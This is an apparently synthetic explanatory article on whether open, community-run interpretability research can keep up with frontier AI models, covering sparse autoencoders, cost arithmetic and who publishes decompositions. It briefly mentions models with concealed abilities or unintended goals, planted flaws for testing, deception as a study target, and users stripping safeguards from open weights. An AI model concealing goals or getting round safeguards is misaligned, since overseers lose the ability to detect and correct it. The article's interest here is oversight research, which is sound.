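# Can open, community-run interpretability keep pace with frontier AI models?

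## What feature decompositions are, and what keeping pace would mean

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Developers design a language model's training, but nobody writes the rules that the finished model follows. Training sets billions of numerical parameters, and what they compute together is mostly unknown. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by 29 researchers from companies, universities and non-profits, counts a network as understood when someone can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it. The review divides the work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions.

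A few companies train the most capable models and let outsiders use most of them only through a product or a programming interface. Many interpretability researchers work outside these companies, in universities, non-profits and start-ups or on their own time. Whether they can keep up depends partly on what the work involves. Much of it begins with a feature decomposition, which rewrites a model's internal activity as a sum of separately meaningful pieces.

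### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model processes text in layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called the activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word). In parts of the model, each of those numbers is the output of one neuron, so the obvious way to analyze the model is neuron by neuron.

In image models this partly worked. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the image classifier InceptionV1 and found neurons that detect curves at a particular angle, neurons that detect dog heads from any side, and one neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images that the researchers generated to excite this last neuron contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, so it was not detecting something subtle that cats and cars share. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic.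 If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one connection between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings, which nobody can study one at a time.

Language models have the same problem. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a very small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more useful concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons, instead of its own neuron. The directions overlap and interfere, but the interference is tolerable as long as few concepts are present at once.

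Superposition is a hypothesis, and it probably doesn't fully explain why neurons are polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could fire at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons. In their example, a model has a single on-off neuron and four equally common concepts, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the average prediction loss is about 0.8. If it fires for two and the model splits its prediction between them, the loss is about 0.7, so training favors the polysemantic neuron. They gave up on building interpretable models from scratch and instead decomposed ordinary models after training.

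### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simple network that researchers train on the activations of the first. They run the model on a large body of text, save its activations at one place (harvesting, for short), and train the SAE to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. In the notation of McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, which documents a set of decompositions that Google made for its Gemma 3 models, an SAE has two parts:

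```
encoder:   f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
decoder:   x̂(f) = W_dec f + b_dec
```

Here x is the activation, a list of n numbers. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds an offset, and applies σ, a function that sets small and negative values to zero. The result, f, is a list of M numbers, nearly all of them zero. M, the SAE's width, is much larger than n. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, called a latent, and f gives the amount of each latent to add. The sum, x̂, should be close to x.

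Training minimises a loss with two terms:

```
L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of non-zero entries in f)
```

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second charges a price λ for every latent in use.

A toy example shows how individual neurons can mislead. Suppose a model has two neurons and represents three concepts: French text along the direction (1, 0), legal language along (0, 1), and recipes along (0.6, 0.8). At strength 5, a French passage gives the activation (5, 0), a legal passage (0, 5), and a recipe (3, 4). Both neurons are polysemantic, since each fires for recipes and one other concept. Anyone reading the neurons directly could mistake the recipe for a French contract.

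Suppose an SAE has one latent along each direction, offsets of zero, and a σ that sets every value below 4.5 to zero. For the recipe, the encoder computes 3 for French, 4 for law and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 for recipes. σ keeps only the 5, so the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) and the error is zero. With λ = 1, the loss is 1. Three units of French plus four of law would also reconstruct (3, 4) exactly, but that takes two latents, so the loss would be 2. The same SAE fails on an actual French contract with activation (5, 5). The encoder computes 5, 5 and 7, so all three latents fire, the decoder returns (9.2, 10.6), and the squared error is 49. Real models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so directions need not overlap this much, but the method still relies on concepts rarely occurring together.

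Real SAEs must also learn their directions from data, and the latents come without names. Early SAEs used a σ that set negative values to zero, and penalised the sum of the entries in f. Later ones keep only the K largest entries or, as in *Gemma Scope 2*, learn a separate threshold for each latent.

An SAE shows what a layer represents but not how the layer computed it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda studied transcoders, which learn to produce the output of a layer's MLP (the block that contains the neurons) from its input using sparse latents. This lets researchers trace how latents in one layer feed latents in the next. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* uses a cross-layer transcoder, which approximates the MLPs of many layers jointly, so a concept that several layers share can appear as one latent instead of several partial copies.

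### From the Circuits thread to the first SAEs

One early project in this field was open by design. In March 2020 the six-member *Zoom In* group, all at OpenAI, invited outsiders to collaborate on studying "circuits", the connected groups of neurons that carry out a step of a computation. The collaboration ran through a public Slack channel belonging to Distill, an online machine learning journal. Distill described InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons as "on a scale that a group effort could attack". Anyone could propose an article, and newcomers could ask for a small project to start on. Earlier authors decided what to include, and an uninvolved editor settled disagreements.

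Nine articles came out of it. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, reported that the channel had over 300 members, of whom about 20 were active and about ten were researchers with their own circuits projects. By then the group estimated that it understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage of the early layers. The model was public and people outside the company could join, but a company team was central to the work and most members did not take an active part.

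Inspecting neurons by hand worked much less well for language models. In 2022 Anthropic researchers published a theoretical study of superposition, and two groups then addressed the problem with the same method, sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In September 2023 Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) reported SAEs trained on two small public models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. The five authors came from EleutherAI (a non-profit that grew out of a volunteer group), the MATS training programme, the Bristol AI Safety Centre and Apollo Research. They relied on grants and donated computing time, and a single training run took under an hour on one graphics card. Bricken and colleagues, 24 authors at Anthropic, followed on 4 October with SAEs for a one-layer model. They trained on 8 billion activations, compared with at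 most 50 million for Cunningham's group, and focused on a run that decomposed the activations of 512 neurons into 4,096 latents.

Each group drew on the other's work. Cunningham and colleagues started from Anthropic's theory of superposition, and Bricken and colleagues acknowledged the independent results in their introduction. The outside group also relied on OpenAI, which donated the credits for the automated interpretation used to label its latents. GPT-4 wrote a description of a latent from passages on which the latent fired, and a second OpenAI model used the description to predict where the latent would fire in other passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual firing. The latents scored higher than both single neurons and the directions produced by older statistical methods, though the advantage shrank in deeper layers and nearly vanished in the last one.

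Five people with borrowed hardware had matched a company team to within a few weeks. But both groups were working on tiny models, so their results don't show how well either would have managed with a commercial one.

### Open models, closed models and access

Training an SAE requires reading a model's activations, so whether outside researchers can do it depends on how the developer releases the model. People outside the company can use a closed model only through its product or interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model, save and alter its activations, and retrain it. A fully open model, such as Pythia, also comes with its training data and with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Researchers can use the data to trace a behaviour back to the text that may have caused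 it, and the checkpoints to find when in training a latent appeared.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies access by what a researcher can do with the model. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs, which is enough to run a set of test questions or search for harmful answers by trial and error. White-box access means reading and changing activations and weights. It allows more efficient attacks, which use the model's gradients to find inputs that break it, as well as fine-tuning, which can bring out dormant abilities, and mechanistic interpretability. The paper treats training data, documentation and internal test results as a separate category, since even complete access to the weights does not supply them.

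Researchers can have white-box access to a closed model. The developer's staff have it, and the developer can extend it to others. Casper and colleagues describe an intermediate arrangement in which outsiders can run any analysis they like, but the developer keeps control of the model and nobody can copy its parameters.

Without such an arrangement, an outsider has nothing to train an SAE on. The alternative is to decompose an open-weight model and hope that the findings carry over to closed ones. Olah and colleagues claimed in 2020 that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks, which would justify that hope, but they labelled the claim speculative. Bricken and colleagues took their own results as a sign that features have some existence beyond individual models. It is much harder to tell how far this holds between a small public model and a frontier one, and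 a good part of the case for open work depends on the answer.

### Who disagrees, and about what

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". He was willing to bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, but he thought AI systems amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aims to have tools that reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, much sooner than he was willing to bet.

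His essay contains an argument for large institutions, though he does not present it as one. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model whose internals outsiders could not access. He called for more spending by companies, rules requiring them to disclose how they use interpretability, and export controls on chips to allow more time. He also called for many more academic and independent researchers, because much of the work doesn't need huge computing resources. He did not ask companies to open their models, and in a footnote he listed users' ability to remove safeguards as an added danger of open weights. He wrote that Anthropic would also try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, which is some reason to expect it to keep part of what it learns private.

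*AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and two colleagues, 2025) argued that closed interfaces were the bottleneck in interpretability research. Its main evidence was that researchers had concentrated on the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1, even though the paper considered OpenAI's reasoning models superior, because OpenAI gave no view of its models' internals. Reasoning models work through a long internal monologue before they answer. The paper proposed giving researchers access to models without publishing the weights. Under the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a system directed by David Bau of Northeastern University, researchers send their code to the model, and the provider keeps the parameters and can monitor what leaves.

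This submission to the US government's AI Action Plan reads as advocacy. Bau runs the system it recommends, and McGrath co-founded an interpretability company. Its forecast that closed AI firms will decline as AOL did rests on an analogy rather than measurements. The observation about DeepSeek R1 is better evidence, since it suggests that researchers study models whose internals they can access even when stronger models exist.

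In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist and entrepreneur Andy Konwinski makes a broader argument for involving more people. He writes that safety is error correction, and that more mistakes are found when more people look. He wants a research commons with frontier-scale computing, though he concedes that even a well-funded one would not match the budgets of the largest companies. His essay is about AI research in general, so it doesn't establish whether more people would help with this particular kind of work.

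Amodei and Bau's group both think that understanding lags behind capability, and both want outsiders involved. The crux seems to be whether outsiders need to see inside the strongest models. If methods and findings from open-weight models transfer, company staff can apply published work to their own systems, and lack of access to closed models hinders independent research only a little. If some dangerous behaviour appears only in the strongest models, or if the public has reason to distrust what a developer reports about its own product, work on open models cannot replace outside access to the closed ones.

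### Three measures of pace

Testing any of this requires a more exact definition of "keeping pace". The simplest measure is *release lag*, the time from a model's release to the first public decomposition of it. Release lag can overstate progress because a single SAE on a single layer counts the same as a full suite, which is a set of decompositions covering many layers of a model or model family. The lag keeps growing for a closed model whose developer publishes nothing, and an average over only the models that have been decomposed leaves those cases out.

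*Coverage* is the share of a model's layers, and of the concepts it represents, that a decomposition reaches. McDougall and colleagues provide SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Their widest SAEs, with about a million latents, exist for only four layers of each model, and their cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models. Coverage of concepts is harder to measure than coverage of layers, because nobody knows how many concepts a model represents. Amodei thought that even a small model might hold a billion or more, which would put Anthropic's 30 million features at 3% or less, but the billion is a guess. A more checkable test is to replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text, which shows how much its predictions depend on what the SAE missed. When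 Cunningham and colleagues did this at one layer of Pythia-70M, perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely options for the next token) rose from 25 to 40.

The last measure, *usefulness for a safety question*, is whether a decomposition helps someone answer a question such as whether a model has a concealed ability or a goal that its developer never intended, and whether it helps more than methods that need fewer resources. This applies the standard of Sharkey and colleagues to safety, so a catalogue of neatly labelled latents doesn't count as useful until somebody predicts or controls something with it. Usefulness is the hardest of the three to measure. A fair test needs a question whose answer the experimenters already know, for instance because they planted the flaw themselves, and a comparison group without the decomposition.

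## What it costs to decompose a large model

Release lag and coverage both depend on what a decomposition costs. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Gemma Scope*, the paper on Google DeepMind's first large suite of SAEs, that the expense of training a comprehensive suite was limiting research outside industry. Earlier methods, such as training a simple classifier to detect one chosen concept in the activations, cost very little by comparison. If decomposition is so expensive that only large institutions can pay for it, there is a straightforward case for leaving it to them.

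Decomposing a large model can cost from a few dollars to tens of billions, depending on how much of it someone wants to decompose. The calculations are simple enough to do by hand.

### Three costs

Harvesting activations, storing them and training the SAE each have a simple cost formula:

```
harvesting      2 × N × T            operations
storage         T × n × b × L        bytes
SAE training    6 × 2 × n × M × T    operations per SAE
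```

N is the number of active parameters, T the number of tokens, b the bytes per number and L the number of layers saved. As before, n is the length of an activation and M the SAE's width.

Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a small part of the network. Training takes about six operations instead of two: two to compute the output and four to work out how each weight should change. An SAE has n × M weights in its encoder and as many again in its decoder, which accounts for the extra factor of 2.

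Sparse kernels, routines that skip multiplications by zero, can lower the last figure. The encoder still has to compute a value for every latent to find which are active, and that accounts for a sixth of the total computation. The later steps use only the active latents, perhaps a hundred out of a million, so the saving can approach a factor of six.

The formula for SAE training depends on the length of the model's activations rather than its number of parameters, and that length grows much more slowly. Gemma 2 9B has activations of 3,584 numbers, and a model with a hundred times as many parameters may have activations only twice as long. An SAE of a given width would then take only twice as much compute to train on the larger model. Harvesting and training take equal compute when M = N / 6n, which is about 420,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B. With a narrower SAE, most of the compute goes into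 running the model, and with a wider one, most goes into training the SAE.

Lieberum and colleagues saved activations for 8 billion tokens at one place in Gemma 2 9B, using four bytes per number. This took about 100 TiB of disk (a tebibyte, or TiB, is 1.1 terabytes), close to the 104 TiB that the storage formula gives. A lab can instead feed activations straight into the SAE and then delete them, but it must then run the model again to train a second SAE with different settings. Lieberum and colleagues calculate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually costs at least ten times less than regenerating them.

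### One layer of a trillion-parameter model

*Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a run on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire collected activations from a single layer for 3 billion tokens, roughly half the length of English Wikipedia. The activations took up about 33 TB after compression. Each node of eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten nodes finished in six hours, for a total of 480 GPU-hours.

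Rental prices vary by chip and provider, and Goodfire doesn't say which chip it used. The harvest would cost $1,440 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, or $4,800 at $10. A small research grant could cover either amount, though a few years ago this model would have been considered far beyond the reach of outsiders.

Goodfire doesn't give the model's dimensions either, so the calculations from here on use the figures usually given for Kimi K2: 32 billion active parameters, 61 layers, activations of 7,168 numbers and 15.5 trillion training tokens. They also assume two bytes per number. The uncompressed activations would then fill 43 TB, so Goodfire's 33 TB would mean compression removed about a quarter, which is plausible. The harvest took about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. Training the model took about 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or 3.0 × 10²⁴, so the harvest used less than 0.01% as many.

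The $1,440 covers only the harvest. Goodfire then trained an SAE and used its latents to steer the model while it reasoned, but the post doesn't give the SAE's width or how well it reconstructs the activations. Training an SAE with a million latents would take about 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations, somewhat more than the harvest. The $1,440 also leaves out staff, failed attempts and preparing the text. If the text includes the model's own answers, someone has to generate them first, which is much slower per token than reading because the model has to produce each token before starting the next. These are also Goodfire's own figures, from a post that also serves to recruit engineers.

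Decomposing a large model also takes a minimum amount of hardware. Goodfire needed eight GPUs just to hold the model, no matter how few tokens it processed, so a volunteer with one good graphics card can't do the same job more slowly.

### More layers and more latents

A single pass through the model produces the activations of every layer, so harvesting all 61 layers of Kimi K2 takes no more computation than harvesting one. But to save them all at Goodfire's speed, each node would have to write about 12 gigabytes per second, instead of 0.2 for one layer, and the disks would probably become the bottleneck. Training a separate SAE for each layer also takes 61 times as much computation as training one.

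A decomposition that spans layers can require many more weights than one that handles each layer separately. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent that reads from one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one, with a separate direction for each. Suppose every layer of a 61-layer model gets the same number of latents. Separate transcoders need 61 encoder matrices and 61 decoder matrices, or 122 in all. A cross-layer transcoder needs 61 encoders and 61 + 60 + … + 1 = 1,891 decoders, or 1,952 matrices in all, which makes 16 times as many weights. Doubling the number of layers would almost quadruple the cross-layer total.

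McDougall and colleagues faced this growth when they built Gemma Scope 2. They report that a variant of OpenAI's sparse kernels reduced the growth in computation to roughly linear in the number of layers. The weights still had to be held in memory, so they split the decoders across many devices. Their paper is inconsistent about how much the kernels contributed. The introduction presents them as the solution, but an appendix describes them as an experiment that the team did not extend to the type of SAE it released.

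The width an SAE needs is harder to estimate. The best evidence still comes from two company projects from 2024, both on models closed to outsiders. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents at one layer of OpenAI's GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. They found that the number of tokens an SAE needs before it stops improving grows roughly as the width to the power 0.65. Since computation is proportional to width times tokens, it grows as the width to the power 1.65, so ten times as many latents take about 45 times as much computation. They expect this to underestimate the computation needed at very large widths, because each latent would eventually get too little data to learn from.

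They also trained SAEs on a series of smaller models built like GPT-4. Larger models needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error, and adding latents helped them less. So although the training formula doesn't include model size, size still affects the result because larger models need wider SAEs.

When Gao and colleagues replaced a layer's activations in GPT-4 with the reconstruction from a 16-million-latent SAE, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on an older metric, but that metric compares the reconstruction with deleting the activations altogether, which damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good. Their error curves also fitted better when they allowed for some error that no number of latents would remove. If that is right, an SAE of any size would miss part of what the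 layer represents.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents at the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose that location partly because activation vectors are shorter there than inside the MLP, so training takes less compute. About 65% of the largest SAE's latents were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left around 12 million in use. The researchers thought it quite likely that their set of features was orders of magnitude short of complete, and that finding every feature in every layer would take far more compute than training the model did. In a new edition of the paper, Templeton and colleagues (2026) still describe the set as incomplete.

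Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, so nobody outside the company can check that claim for that model. We can check whether something similar holds for Kimi K2, assuming a billion latents and a trillion tokens. The number of latents matches Amodei's guess that even a small model might hold a billion concepts. The token count is fairly close to the figure of about 0.6 trillion we get by extending OpenAI's scaling result from its GPT-4 SAE.

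For one layer, the formula gives 12 × 7,168 × 10⁹ × 10¹², or 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 29 times the compute used to train Kimi K2. The SAE would have 14 trillion weights, about 14 times as many as Kimi K2. Using 0.6 trillion tokens and perfect sparse kernels would reduce the compute for that one layer to about three times what the model's training used.

The table below applies the formulas to several goals, without sparse kernels. Its prices assume $3 per GPU-hour and SAE training at the per-GPU speed of Goodfire's harvest, about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. They exclude storage and staff.

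| Goal for a model like Kimi K2 | Activations, uncompressed | GPU rental | Computation relative to training the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million latents, one layer, 3 billion tokens | 43 TB | $3,400 | 0.02% |
| The same at all 61 layers | 2.6 PB | $124,000 | 0.6% |
| 16 million latents, one layer, 40 billion tokens | 570 TB | $430,000 | 2% |
| The same at all 61 layers | 35 PB | $25 million | 113% |
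| 1 billion latents, one layer, 1 trillion tokens | 14 PB | $640 million | 29 times |
| The same at all 61 layers | 870 PB | $39 billion | about 1,800 times |

Anthropic's claim looks right in general, even without the guess of a billion. Training an SAE the size of OpenAI's at every layer would cost slightly more than training Kimi K2 did. Sparse kernels could cut that to about a fifth, but OpenAI's result suggests that 16 million latents would still miss a lot. Even if a billion is the right number, the last row is probably too high, because many concepts persist from layer to layer and wouldn't need to be learned 61 times.

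### What actual projects have used

Lieberum and colleagues report that Gemma Scope took over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and about 20 PiB of saved activations. The suite has more than 400 SAEs, or more than 2,000 counting versions with different levels of sparsity. Most of the computation went into training so many different SAEs. An SAE with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B takes 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations by the formula, and the timings in the paper imply about a day of training on eight of Google's older TPU chips. Two thousand SAEs of that size would take 29% of the computation used to train GPT-3, assuming GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Most of the SAEs in Gemma Scope were that wide or narrower, though a few were much wider, so the reported figure is about what one would expect. At the rates assumed in the table,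 20% of GPT-3's training would cost about $470,000 today.

McDougall and colleagues report that Gemma Scope 2 involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, five times as much as its predecessor, and training over a trillion parameters. They don't report the total computation. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing 110 petabytes would cost $2.2 million a month, though a project could reduce this by deleting each layer's activations once it had finished with them. Storing Goodfire's 33 terabytes would cost $660 a month.

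A much smaller cluster can produce a suite for smaller models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEs that a team at Alibaba trained on three Qwen3 chat models with 14 Nvidia H20-3e GPUs. The team used 5 to 9 billion tokens and widths of about 16,000 and 65,000. For the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, it trained SAEs at three places in every layer. The paper doesn't give the training time. Assuming the usual dimensions for these models, the formula gives about 2.3 × 10²¹ operations for all the SAEs, less than a twentieth of the total for Gemma Scope. At the speed assumed in the table, 14 GPUs would need about two and a half weeks if nothing went wrong. The hardware still limited the suite. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the team had trained SAEs for only the first nine layers, and it named computational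 expense among its limitations.

At the bottom of the range, Kroonen AI's *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (2026) describes one SAE with 16,384 latents, trained on one layer of a 9-billion-parameter model. The work used about 50 million tokens and took about four hours on a single RTX 4090, a graphics card sold for gaming. Roughly two and a half of those hours went to collecting activations, which fits the formula because the SAE is far too narrow for its own training to take up most of the time. Renting the same card for four hours would cost a few dollars.

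This SAE was trained on 1/160 as much text as most of those in Gemma Scope. A concept that turns up once in 10 million tokens would have appeared about five times in its training text, which is very little to learn from. That may not matter for common concepts, but it probably does for the rare behaviour that a safety researcher may be looking for, unless the researcher chooses text that includes more of it.

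### Ways to spend less

One way to save compute is to start from an existing SAE. Developers make chat models by training a base model further, and the activations change little enough that most of the old latents still apply. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues started with the base models' SAEs and trained them further on chat conversations. They report that this speeds up training but don't say by how much. The same approach should help outsiders when a developer updates an existing model, since they could update the earlier SAEs too. It should help much less when the developer trains a new model from scratch.

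The same team built its multi-layer decompositions from finished single-layer SAEs. Joining the SAEs directly produced many near-duplicate latents, because neighbouring layers often represent the same concept. So the team went through the layers in order, and each time they picked a latent, they removed the most similar latents in later layers. They then let the combined model use many latents at once and gradually reduced that number over 50,000 training steps. Its directions stayed fairly close to where they started, which suggests that the single-layer SAEs, which take less compute to train, had already learned much of what the combined model needed.

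Covering fewer layers also saves compute, especially when the compute needed grows with the square of the number of layers. For every Gemma 3 model, Google trained a multi-layer decomposition on four layers, spread from a quarter to about 85% of the way through the model. If each latent can write only to its own layer and later ones, four layers need 10 decoder matrices, compared with 1,891 for 61 layers. But the decomposition may miss a step of the computation that takes place in a layer left out.

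Gao and colleagues suggested building the SAE as a mixture of experts, so that each activation would pass through only part of it. They expected this to save substantial compute. It would reduce the one large computation that sparse kernels leave in place, which is calculating every latent's value in the encoder. Their paper reports no results for this design.

The largest savings come from trying to understand less of what a model does. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, call it "prohibitively expensive" to understand a frontier model across all of its training data. They propose focusing on a narrow but important set of tasks, such as those that involve deception or refusal. They work at OpenAI, so they are not proposing this because they lack hardware.

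Researchers have trained small models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections and a person can trace them. These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. To explain an existing model, the researchers train a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the activations of the two. So far they have tried this on a four-layer model and very simple tasks. In one task, they changed the sparse model's record of whether a piece of text had opened with a single or a double quotation mark, and the ordinary model became much more likely to close it with the other kind. Whether the method would work for something like deception in a large model is an open question.

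Training an SAE on a narrow domain requires less text and a smaller width. At Goodfire's speed, harvesting activations from one layer of Kimi K2 for 100 million tokens of selected text would take two hours on one node, or about $50 at the assumed rate. But a researcher who trains only on text about deception has already decided what to look for. The resulting SAE can help test a suspicion but is much less likely to reveal a problem nobody thought of.

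### Engineering skill

A project needs people who know how to use GPUs efficiently, as well as money for the GPUs. Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach would have taken closer to a week on the same ten nodes. That would be over 13,000 GPU-hours instead of 480, or about $40,000 instead of $1,440.

Most of the difference came from building on SGLang, an open-source program that companies use to serve models to many users at once. SGLang is fast because it merges unrelated documents into one batch, cuts long documents into pieces and splits the calculations among eight GPUs, all of which make activations harder to record. Goodfire's engineers first had to find a point in each layer where the GPUs had combined their partial results. At that point, they copied the activations into a spare area of GPU memory so that the model could keep running without pausing. A second process moved the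 copies to ordinary memory, and a third sorted them back into documents and wrote them to disk. A sorting mistake would attach activations to the wrong words, and the latents would then appear to respond to unrelated text.

Lieberum and colleagues had a similar problem reading activations from disk fast enough after harvesting them. An SAE is so small that it processes each batch almost at once, and training just one on Gemma 2 9B without idle time required more than 1 GiB of activations per second. They built a system of shared servers that read the data from disk once and supplied it to many SAEs.

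Skill in training matters as much as hardware skill. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without precautions. They set the encoder's starting weights to mirror the decoder's and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the others. With these two changes, only 7% of their 16 million latents were dead. That left about 15 million in use, more than Anthropic had got from an SAE with twice as many latents.

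This kind of advantage doesn't last long once somebody publishes it. OpenAI released its code, and Google's researchers used the same method to set the starting weights for both Gemma Scope suites and adapted OpenAI's sparse kernels. A volunteer group can also copy a training recipe for free. Experience in making ten nodes work together is harder to copy, and a group without access to ten nodes may have few chances to gain it.

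### Which goals are within reach

Decomposing one layer of an open-weight model is cheap, even when the model has a trillion parameters, and so is answering a narrow question about a few layers. An academic group or a funded volunteer could pay for either, provided someone involved can handle the software. A full suite of decompositions for a model with a few billion parameters takes weeks on a small cluster.

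Institutions have a real advantage in building a suite for the largest open-weight models. A million latents at each layer of Kimi K2 would cost about $124,000 by the estimate above. Covering three places per layer at about five levels of sparsity, as Gemma Scope did, would raise that to roughly $1.8 million before storage and salaries. That is well under a tenth of what the model's own training would cost at the same rate, so its developer could easily afford it. A university or non-profit could raise the money once but would have trouble doing so for every major release.

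A complete decomposition is out of reach for everyone, including the companies, so cost gives little reason to expect that they will fully understand their own models while outsiders cannot. The companies have an advantage between about a hundred thousand dollars and some tens of millions, where more money buys wider SAEs and covers more layers. Outsiders don't each have to match that spending, because someone has to pay for a suite of SAEs only once per model. Anyone can download Gemma Scope, for example, without repeating the work. This depends on an organisation that can afford to make such a suite choosing to do so and give it away.

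## Who produces decompositions, of which models, and with what resources

Google DeepMind has built and given away two large suites of decompositions. Other producers are listed on Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can browse latents, read descriptions of what they respond to, and try some of them on new text. It has most of the well-known public decompositions. In mid-October 2026 its front page listed 35 releases, nearly all with the name of a company, research group or person.

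### Who made the 35 releases

Going by those names, companies made nine of the releases, universities five and non-profits two. Three came from participants in a fellowship programme that Anthropic funds. Another 14 list only individuals, and two have "Under Peer Review" in place of names. Individuals therefore look like the largest group, which would be encouraging for volunteer research if they were working alone.

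Most of them have close ties to institutions, though. Four people made 11 of the 14 releases: David Chanin made five, and Adam Karvonen, Andy Arditi and Joseph Bloom made two each. Chanin, a doctoral student at University College London, maintains SAELens, a widely used software library for SAEs, and writes Neuronpedia's blog with the site's founder, Johnny Lin. Bloom was working at Neuronpedia in July 2024, when Lieberum and colleagues thanked him for his help with the Gemma Scope demo. Arditi has held an Anthropic fellowship. Karvonen's SAE Bench, a set of tests for SAEs, grew into a paper with 15 authors, including Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. One of the 14 releases, Temporal Feature Analysis, belongs with the companies' releases because researchers at Goodfire developed the method.

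Eight of the 35 entries aren't feature decompositions, and companies made four of those. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's viewer for attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. Two other Anthropic entries, the Jacobian Lens and Natural Language Autoencoders, turn activations into words or sentences instead of a list of learned directions. The fourth is OpenAI's model with nearly all its weights at zero, which needs no SAE. Anthropic's fellows contributed a tool for tracing computations and a single direction that tracks how closely a model keeps to its assistant character. The last two are a Stanford benchmark for steering methods and a project with MIT's Media Lab that Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* describes as user-interface research.

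| Producer | Entries listed | Decompositions after the recount |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 9 | 6 |
| Anthropic fellows | 3 | 1 |
| Universities | 5 | 3 |
| Non-profits | 2 | 2 |
| Named individuals | 14 | 13 |
| Unnamed | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 35 | 27 |

In the recount, individuals account for an even larger share of the decompositions, almost half. All three university releases come from one group, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University in Shanghai. Anthropic has published some of the best-known SAE research but has no SAE of its own on the list because the large models it decomposed are closed.

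The list also leaves out many small projects. Anyone can upload an SAE to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and many of these never reach Neuronpedia. OpenInterp, a project that hopes to sell monitoring software to companies, claims to have released the first public SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3.6 models, based on its own search of Hugging Face. They cover three layers of the 27-billion-parameter version. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3.6-27B* page offers only the attention-head viewer.

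*Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* is a much more ambitious upload. It has an SAE for each of the model's 64 layers, each with 40,960 latents, trained on 110 million tokens of code. By the formulas in the previous section, this would take about 60 GPU-hours, or $180 at $3 per hour. Its maker wanted it for training a draft model, a small model that speeds up a large one by guessing its next tokens. So one person can apparently cover every layer of a mid-sized model, as long as the text is narrow enough. But the last 60 million tokens of code made the SAEs worse at reconstructing the model's own reasoning text.

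### A few suites hold most of the latents

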